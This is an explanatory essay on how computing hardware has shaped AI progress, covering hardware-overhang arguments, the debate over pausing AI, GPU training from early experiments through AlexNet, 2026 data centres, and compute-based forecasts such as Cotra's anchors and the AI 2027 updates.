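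*Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a discussion of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, notes his point that the order of events also affects how much warning people get of brain emulation. If computing power is the last thing missing, researchers will already have emulated smaller brains, or run a human one slowly. If a good model of the neuron is the last thing missing, they may already have the scans and computers when the model arrives. One participant observed that technology usually advances in small steps, but that emulation might be an exception because its makers would be copying a finished design from nature.

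### Would there be spare hardware?

One objection, already present in Hanson's account of investors, is that they would not leave the hardware idle until the software was perfect. James Miller, another economist in the 2008 debate, pointed out that a group with $300 million could rent computers instead of buying them. If it needed only a thousand hours to prove that its program worked, it might get the use of about $3 billion worth of hardware. He also expected the first emulation to run perhaps ten times slower than a person. By spending heavily and accepting a slow program, people could get the first emulation working long before ordinary buyers could afford to run it, and the world would have years of notice.

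This works if investors can see success coming. But Shulman and Sandberg worried about a field that disappoints for decades and then makes a discovery few people expected. Investors would respond to that discovery too. Most of the world's computers are used for other things, and their owners would rent them to anyone who could earn more with them.

A deeper objection is that finding the software may take a great deal of computing. Bostrom considered the extreme case of replaying evolution in a computer until it produced intelligence. The reading group quotes his estimate of 10^30 to 10^40 flop/s sustained for a year, and a participant calculated that $500 billion would buy only about 10^20 flop/s. Programs that learn from data need much less computing, but the same objection applies. If researchers need powerful machines to find the software, hardware can't get far ahead of it, and they will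 see their programs improve as the machines do.

The objection rules out the long wait, but many copies of the program could still run at once. Suppose researchers train the 10^16 flop/s program from the example for 100 days on a machine that sustains 10^20 flop/s. As soon as training ends, the same machine can run 10,000 copies. The more computing a program takes to find compared with running it, the more copies its makers can run at once. The effect of these copies depends on how good the previous program was. If it was nearly as capable, thousands of copies of it were already at work, and the new ones will change little.

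Others doubt that extra hardware would add much intelligence. According to a forum *Summary* of Thorstad's paper, fifty years of exponential growth in hardware brought diminishing gains in intelligence, which counts against Bostrom's assumption that improvement gets rapidly easier. Shulman and Sandberg had cited much the same record. This record is a reason to doubt that a program given 100 times the computing power will be anything like 100 times as clever, but it does not bear on whether the same machine could run 100 copies of a program already as capable as a person.

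### The argument over pausing AI

Regulation meant to slow AI would create a hardware overhang if it held back software while chips kept improving. Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, noted that several authors had already called for regulation to slow progress and allow more time to make intelligent machines safe. In 2010, Sandberg saw two ways to avoid an overhang. One was to remove software obstacles early, or speed up brain emulation, while hardware was still scarce. The other was to slow Moore's law deliberately, though he asked who would want to do that.

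In February 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that if human-level AI arrived early, takeoff would probably be slower, partly because there would be less of a "compute overhang". A month later the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Critics replied that development would jump forward when the pause ended.

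The size of that jump depends on how long the pause lasts. At the measured rates of growth in speed per dollar, a given budget would buy 15 to 23 per cent more computing after six months, four to eight times as much after five years, and 16 to 59 times as much after ten. The objection is therefore weak against the pause proposed in the letter, but it is a serious one against a long pause that does not restrict chipmaking. Even then, these figures may overstate the jump, because AI companies pay for much of the progress in chips and would probably buy fewer if they could not train larger models. A jump might also be acceptable if researchers used the pause to learn how to make AI safe.

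By 2025 Yudkowsky was proposing to restrict hardware as well. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called for an international halt under which nobody could run more than about eight of the best GPUs of 2024 without monitoring. Eight of Nvidia's H200s, a leading chip of that year, together peak at about 8 × 10^15 flop/s in FP16, just under what one copy of the program in the example needs. A program ten times more efficient would fit under the limit, so Yudkowsky and Soares also wanted to outlaw publishing research into more efficient AI methods.

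Other recent discussion concerns a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems speed up AI research while hardware stays fixed. This requires essentially the same condition as Shulman's model, that each round of better software adds enough research effort to make the next round come sooner. If so, halting chip production would not be enough to prevent rapid change, because AI systems could keep improving on the machines already installed.

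## Did graphics processors and supercomputers bring the AI progress expected of them?

Graphics processors did bring rapid progress in AI, but through the training of neural networks rather than the brain simulations that many hardware forecasters had in mind. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training program repeatedly shows the network examples, measures its errors and changes the weights slightly to reduce them, so nobody writes the network's rules by hand.

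As of late 2026, AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. They have also helped settle mathematical problems that had been open for decades. None of this would have been possible on the hardware of 2008, but cheaper chips account for less of the progress than higher spending and better methods do.

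### One layer of a neural network

A network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the total. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 500 units has 500,000 weights. For each image, it does one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 1 million flop in total.

A GPU that processed one image at a time would be idle most of the time, because it would have to fetch 500,000 weights from memory and do only two operations with each. Nvidia's GTX 280, from 2008, can fetch about 35 billion FP32 numbers per second, which would limit it to 70 gigaflops, a ninth of its usable peak of 622.

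If the program handles 200 images together, the card can fetch each weight once and use it 200 times. The layer's work is then to multiply a 500 × 1,000 matrix of weights by a 1,000 × 200 matrix of inputs:

2 × 500 × 1,000 × 200 = 200 million flop

The weights, inputs and results total 800,000 numbers, so the card does 250 operations for each number it moves, more than the 18 or so needed to keep it busy.

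Training takes about three times as much arithmetic as running the network. After measuring the errors, the program does two more multiplications of the same size for each layer, one to find how much each weight contributed to the errors and one to pass the errors back to the layer before. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives the resulting rule:

training compute ≈ 2 × connections × 3 × examples × passes through the data

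Neural networks also tolerate low precision, which suited graphics cards that were slow in FP64. Each change to the weights is small and already approximate, because it is based on a sample of the data, and later changes can correct rounding errors. AI developers have moved from 32-bit to 16-bit and then 8-bit numbers, usually keeping a few sensitive totals at higher precision.

### The first experiments

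Graphics cards let researchers train much larger networks than before. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (2009), Raina, Madhavan and Ng worked with deep belief networks, which learn patterns from unlabelled data one layer at a time. The published networks they looked at had 1.6 to 3.8 million weights, and they wanted to train networks with 100 million. They timed the training of single layers on a GTX 280 graphics card and on the dual-core processor of the same PC.

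| Weights in the layer | CPU time per million examples | GPU time per million examples | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 million | 8 minutes | 39 seconds | 13 |
| 4.2 million | 50 minutes | 3 minutes | 16 |
| 37 million | 26 hours | 23 minutes | 68 |
| 45 million | 35 hours | 29 minutes | 73 |

Raina and colleagues attributed the largest speed-ups to the GPU's efficiency on large matrices, but their timings suggest that the main reason was that the CPU slowed down. From the second row to the last, the GPU's time per weight fell by an eighth, while the CPU's almost quadrupled. If the CPU had kept its earlier pace, the last speed-up would have been 19-fold. On networks whose units were each connected to only a small patch of the image, the GPU was about ten times as fast as the CPU.

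Even a tenfold speedup changed what a small group could try. The Stanford researchers cut the time to train a four-layer network with 96 million weights from several weeks to about a day.

Raina and colleagues also found that moving data to and from the card could take longer than the calculation. In their example, multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices took 20 milliseconds, of which they attributed only 0.5 per cent to arithmetic. That share can't be right, because it implies 2 billion operations in a tenth of a millisecond, or 20 teraflops, which is over 20 times the card's advertised peak. The timer may have stopped when the CPU issued the instruction, before the card finished. At the 364 gigaflops that Intel's engineers measured on the same model of card, the arithmetic would take about a quarter of the 20 milliseconds. Raina and colleagues' remedy, which was sound in any case, was to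 keep the weights in the card's memory throughout training and send the examples over in large batches.

A year later, the Swiss group of Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) used the same model of card to train plain neural networks on 60,000 images of handwritten digits. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, they called their training algorithm "ancient". Their best network had 12.1 million weights and took 114.5 hours to train. It misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, compared with 39 for the best earlier method, which was more complicated. The card did the training calculations 40 times as fast as the CPU, so the run would have taken about half a year without it.

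The authors concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software", but their experiment supports a weaker claim. A difference of four digits in 10,000 could easily be chance, so the result shows that a simple method had caught up with the complicated ones, not that it had overtaken them. The method also depended on both speed and a technique that earlier researchers had developed. Before each pass through the data, the program rotated, stretched and distorted the digits, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice. This stopped such a large network from just memorising the examples.

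The Swiss program ran at 5 per cent of the card's usable peak speed at most. It changed the weights after every image, at up to 5 billion weights per second, which is 30 gigaflops at six operations per weight.

### AlexNet

Neural networks became the main approach to AI after the 2012 round of an annual contest to recognise objects in photographs. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, entered a network now known as AlexNet. Entrants could make five guesses per image. AlexNet was wrong on 15.3 per cent of the images, and the runner-up on 26.2 per cent.

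The Toronto group trained it for five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 gaming cards, which cost about $500 each and had a peak of 1.58 teraflops in FP32. Those figures give an estimate of the training compute. At full speed for five and a half days, the cards would have done

2 × 1.58 × 10^12 flop/s × 475,000 seconds = 1.5 × 10^18 flop

If they ran at a third of their peak on average, the total was about 5 × 10^17 flop. Counting the operations gives a check that doesn't depend on this assumption. One image takes 1.43 billion flop to process, and training used 1.2 million images 90 times each:

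1.43 × 10^9 × 3 × 1.2 × 10^6 × 90 = 4.6 × 10^17 flop

The two methods agree closely, and together they imply that the cards ran at about 31 per cent of their peak.

Supercomputers had been able to do this much arithmetic for 15 years. ASCI Red would have needed about four days at its 1997 Linpack speed, or nine days at 31 per cent of its peak. But in 1997 nobody had the data. The contest's images came from ImageNet, a collection of more than 15 million photographs that researchers gathered from the web and paid online workers to label. A weapons laboratory also would not have lent its largest machine to students for weeks of trial and error. With two gaming cards in a PC, a student could keep testing new designs as earlier ones failed.

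Methods from supercomputing soon became useful too. In 2012 Google trained a neural network with a billion connections on 1,000 machines with 16,000 CPU cores. A year later, *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, a paper from Ng's group at Stanford, reported training a neural network of the same size in a couple of days on three machines. Each machine had four GPUs, and a fast network of the kind used in supercomputers connected them. Later AI machines also connected GPUs through fast networks, on a far larger scale.

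### From flop per second to total flop

Estimates of the brain's speed indicate how fast a computer must be to run a human-level program, but not how much computing it takes to find one. By 2022 a single chip was arguably fast enough, but nobody had a human-level program to run on it. Nvidia's H100, which came out that year, has a peak of 989 teraflops in FP16, according to *Hardware Assumptions and Units*. That is almost exactly the 10^15 flop/s that Carlsmith thought would probably be enough to match a brain, though the chip's 80 gigabytes of memory are far short of what Moravec had allowed.

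AI developers find their programs through training, so forecasters began to track the total number of operations in a training run. Before about 2010, this number doubled every 20 months, roughly in line with Moore's law, according to a 2022 study by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues of systems going back to the 1950s. Since 2010 it has grown 4.4-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, doubling every five or six months. Over a decade, the older rate multiplies training compute by 64 and the newer one by 2.7 million. For the leading language models, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the growth at fivefold a year.

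The largest training run that Epoch AI had estimated by mid-2026 was for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI. It took an estimated 5 × 10^26 flop or so, a billion times AlexNet's total. The table shows how such an increase can come about, using a hypothetical run of that size on 200,000 H100s operating at 31 per cent of peak, as AlexNet's processors did.

| | AlexNet, 2012 | Run of 5 × 10^26 flop | Increase |
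|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2 | 200,000 | 100,000-fold |
| Peak per chip (teraflops) | 1.58 (FP32) | 989 (FP16) | 626-fold |
| Days | 5.5 | 94 | 17-fold |

An H100 is 626 times as fast as a GTX 580 but cost about $30,000, 60 times as much, so speed per dollar rose only about tenfold. Most of the increase in computing power came from spending more on hardware, $6 billion compared with $1,000. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* similarly finds that larger clusters of chips have probably been the biggest source of growth in training compute since 2018, with longer runs and faster chips also important.

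Growth at this pace can't last without a large increase in chip production. The computing power used in training runs is growing fivefold a year, but the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold. For now, developers can make up the difference by using a larger share of the world's chips for each run or by making each run longer.

### AI data centres in 2026

The hardware now fills some of the largest industrial sites in the world. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* measures their capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak performance of one H100 chip. The leading sites had about 100,000 H100-equivalents in mid-2024. Epoch AI reports that the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

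The next table lists Epoch AI's estimates for the five largest sites by computing power in late 2026, based on satellite images, permits and other evidence. The exaflops are calculated at 989 teraflops per H100-equivalent.

| Site | H100-equivalents | Power for computing (megawatts) | Peak in FP16 (exaflops) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI), Memphis | 1,475,000 | 1,246 | 1,459 |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 1,019,000 | 824 | 1,008 |
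| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 818,000 | 1,037 | 809 |
| Prometheus (Meta) | 770,000 | 676 | 762 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 769,000 | 636 | 761 |

Colossus 2 draws 30 times as much power as LineShine, the fastest machine on the TOP500 list, and its peak speed is more than 500 times as high. Most of the difference in speed arises because Colossus 2's peak is for arithmetic on shorter numbers than the 64-bit ones used to rate LineShine.

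An advertised figure for "AI exaflops" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the precision. At FP8, Colossus 2's peak would double to about 2,900 exaflops. Nvidia often doubles its figures again by assuming that half the weights in each small group are zero, which lets the chip skip them. Using FP4 arithmetic and this assumption, it advertises a single GB200 NVL72 rack at 1.44 exaflops. Without the assumption, the rack peaks at 0.18 exaflops in FP16 and about 0.003 exaflops in FP64, which is about three times Roadrunner's speed.

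Most of the world's AI computing is outside these five sites. An Epoch AI analysis, *Largest AI Data Center*, puts AI chip sales through the end of 2025 at 20.2 million H100-equivalents, with a combined peak of about 20,000 exaflops in FP16. In the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the United States had about 75 per cent of the total performance and China 15 per cent. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a Huawei site at Horinger, in China, has 7 per cent of the computing power of the largest American site.

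*Trends in AI Supercomputers* also projected that the leading system of 2030 would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and reach 2 × 10^22 flop/s in 16-bit arithmetic, as much as all the AI chips sold through 2025 combined. If the performance record keeps doubling every seven months, it will reach that level around the start of 2029. Building plans point to slower growth, because the largest site Epoch expects by January 2028 would have 3.7 million H100-equivalents, and the trend would require almost six million.

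Funding may limit hardware growth before engineering does. Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Kurzweil expected spending on all computing to reach that level by 2030.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made the best-known forecast based on training compute in 2020. She asked when someone could afford to train an AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her calculation started from Carlsmith's estimate for the brain and compared training with six quantities from biology, which she called anchors. One was the computing a brain does while a person grows up:

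10^15 flop/s × 10^9 seconds (about 32 years) = 10^24 flop

The highest anchor was the computing done by the nervous systems of all the animals in our evolutionary past, about 10^41 flop. For three of the anchors in between, Cotra imagined a network that takes about as much computing to run as a brain. She estimated how many examples a network of that size would need, and multiplied by the time it takes to see whether an action has succeeded, which might be seconds or years. She based the last anchor on the amount of information in the human genome.

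She gave each anchor a probability, then estimated when the largest training run would reach it. She assumed that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years, that better algorithms would halve the operations needed every two to three years, and that budgets would grow. This gave an even chance of such an AI by about 2050. In 2022 she brought the date forward to about 2040.

This was a clear improvement on dates based on the price of a brain-equivalent computer, because it included the resources needed to find the software. It also replaced Kurzweil's guess of a decade for software with assumptions that people could check. One of these was too cautious for language models, because their algorithms have improved much faster than she assumed.

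But the anchors span 17 orders of magnitude, so the date depended heavily on the weight given to each. Training runs passed the lowest anchor in 2022, and Grok 4's total is 500 times that anchor. If 10^24 flop had been enough with the methods of the time, human-level AI would have arrived by then. Cotra had given that anchor little weight. Yudkowsky objected to the whole approach. He thought the amount of computing that evolution or a brain used is almost no help in estimating what a different design would need, and that one new algorithm could make the anchors irrelevant.

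### A forecast based on the speed of research

The most prominent forecast of late 2026 relies on measurements of AI research rather than on biology. The AI Futures Project, a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025. Its model still starts from hardware, combining training compute and algorithmic efficiency into a quantity called effective compute. A method that needs half as many operations counts the same as a machine twice as fast. The difficulty is estimating how much effective compute a given ability requires.

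The group first answered this by extrapolating the length of programming tasks that AI could complete. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knew what task length would amount to full automation. They preferred a newer measure, uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work with AI's help. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so they extrapolated the doubling of uplift minus 1.

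In November 2026 new evidence sharply changed the forecast. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, with access to internal data and staff. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes its findings. METR combined many test scores into one index and found that Anthropic's models had gained about 15 points a year until October 2025 and about 29 a year after that, 1.9 times the earlier pace. METR concluded that faster growth in training compute could not explain the change, although the public version of its report omits the evidence. It guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the extra speed.

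Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, worked out what this would mean. AI's share of the acceleration gives a pace of

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7 times the historical rate

Three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large effect by November at under 4 per cent. The group stressed that speeding up progress 1.7-fold is much harder than making employees 1.7 times as productive. Progress also depends on computing power for experiments, which faster programmers do not increase.

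They then estimated when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive. They defined this roughly as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones, even if the humans were the best in the world.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, adjusted to match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in AI's skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
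| Growth in uplift for each point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how many of Anthropic's research tasks AI can automate | late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in uplift, as reported by staff | mid-2028 |

All the authors concluded that this AI would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They gave AI a 35 to 65 per cent chance of outperforming top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

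These dates have a better basis than Kurzweil's because they start from research that AI is already doing. But they are sensitive to how METR estimated the difficulty of the test questions, with different methods giving speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9 times. At 1.1, an 80 per cent share for AI would mean that it was speeding up progress by only 8 per cent. The other methods give the dates some support, but several of them also rely on figures from Anthropic or on staff's estimates of their own productivity.

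The AI Futures Project's forecasts have also moved back and forth. Its *AI Futures Model*, published in December 2025, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because it expected less help from AI before that point. Eleven months later, the group's forecast was back to 2027. The dates moved because the group had changed its view of how much AI was helping researchers, and it had learned nothing dramatic about hardware in between.

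### How much of the progress came from hardware?

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, made the best-known case for hardware as the main cause in a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that over 70 years researchers had repeatedly built human knowledge into their programs, which helped at first, but that general methods able to use more computing power always did better eventually because computing kept getting cheaper. In chess, programs that searched huge numbers of positions beat those built around human understanding of the game. In speech recognition and computer vision, programs that relied on learning similarly overtook those that relied on human knowledge.

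Cireşan's work on digits fits this account well, since an old general method matched newer specialised ones once it could run 40 times faster. AlexNet fits less well. It was a convolutional network, which applies the same small filter to every part of an image. People designed it that way because they knew that a cat looks the same in the left corner as in the right. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made this point in a reply to Sutton, and added that such designs still needed human ingenuity, but in a different place. Sutton's argument is a good guide to which methods last, but it doesn't imply that faster machines automatically bring progress, because somebody has to invent a method that can use them.

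Sara Hooker, then at Google, argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that an idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it isn't the best one. The training algorithm behind AlexNet was well known by the 1980s, and convolutional networks were reading handwritten digits by 1989, but a chip that suited them came only two decades later, from the games industry. Hooker suggested that capsule networks, an image-recognition design, may have lost out because their operations run poorly on GPUs.

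The history of language models supports Hooker. Until 2017 the leading models processed text one word at a time, and each step depended on the result of the one before. The transformer, a design from Google, processes all the words of a training text at once, mostly with large matrix multiplications. That made it very well suited to GPUs, and almost every leading language model since has used it. The second half of Hooker's claim, that better ideas may have lost, is very hard to test because nobody has spent billions of dollars on chips for the ideas that lost.

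Other researchers have tried to measure the causes. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found in 2020 that the best methods of 2019 needed 44 times less computing than AlexNet to reach the same accuracy. If those methods had run as efficiently as AlexNet did on the same two gaming cards, training would have taken three hours. For language models, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, or a 2.8-fold improvement each year.

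That rate can be combined with the growth in training compute and in speed per dollar. Effective compute has grown about 12-fold a year (4.4 × 2.8). Because the factors multiply, the shares in the table are calculated from their logarithms.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms and data | 2.8-fold | 41% |
| More spending and longer runs | 2.9- to 3.3-fold | 43 to 48% |
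| More speed per dollar | 1.3- to 1.5-fold | 11 to 16% |

The first row is the least certain. Ho and colleagues estimated a halving time of 5 to 14 months, which puts algorithms' share between 29 and 53 per cent. Their own breakdown, which used a different method, put that share lower, at roughly 5 to 40 per cent. The row also includes better training data, because the estimate can't separate its effect from that of better algorithms.

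Dividing the credit this way also hides how much the causes depend on one another. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tested many of the new algorithms in small experiments and could explain only a small part of the estimated gain. They found that the transformer's advantage over older designs grows with the amount of computing. That advantage would have been slight on a small 2012 machine, so some of the gain attributed to algorithms in the table would not exist without the hardware. The dependence also works the other way, since investors would probably not have paid for 200,000 chips if larger networks had not kept improving.

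Methods may have mattered more than hardware in the most recent acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures of ability, and traced it to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in many steps before answering. Reasoning models were a change in how people train and use networks, but they also increased the demand for chips, because writing out pages of reasoning takes far more arithmetic per question than answering at once.
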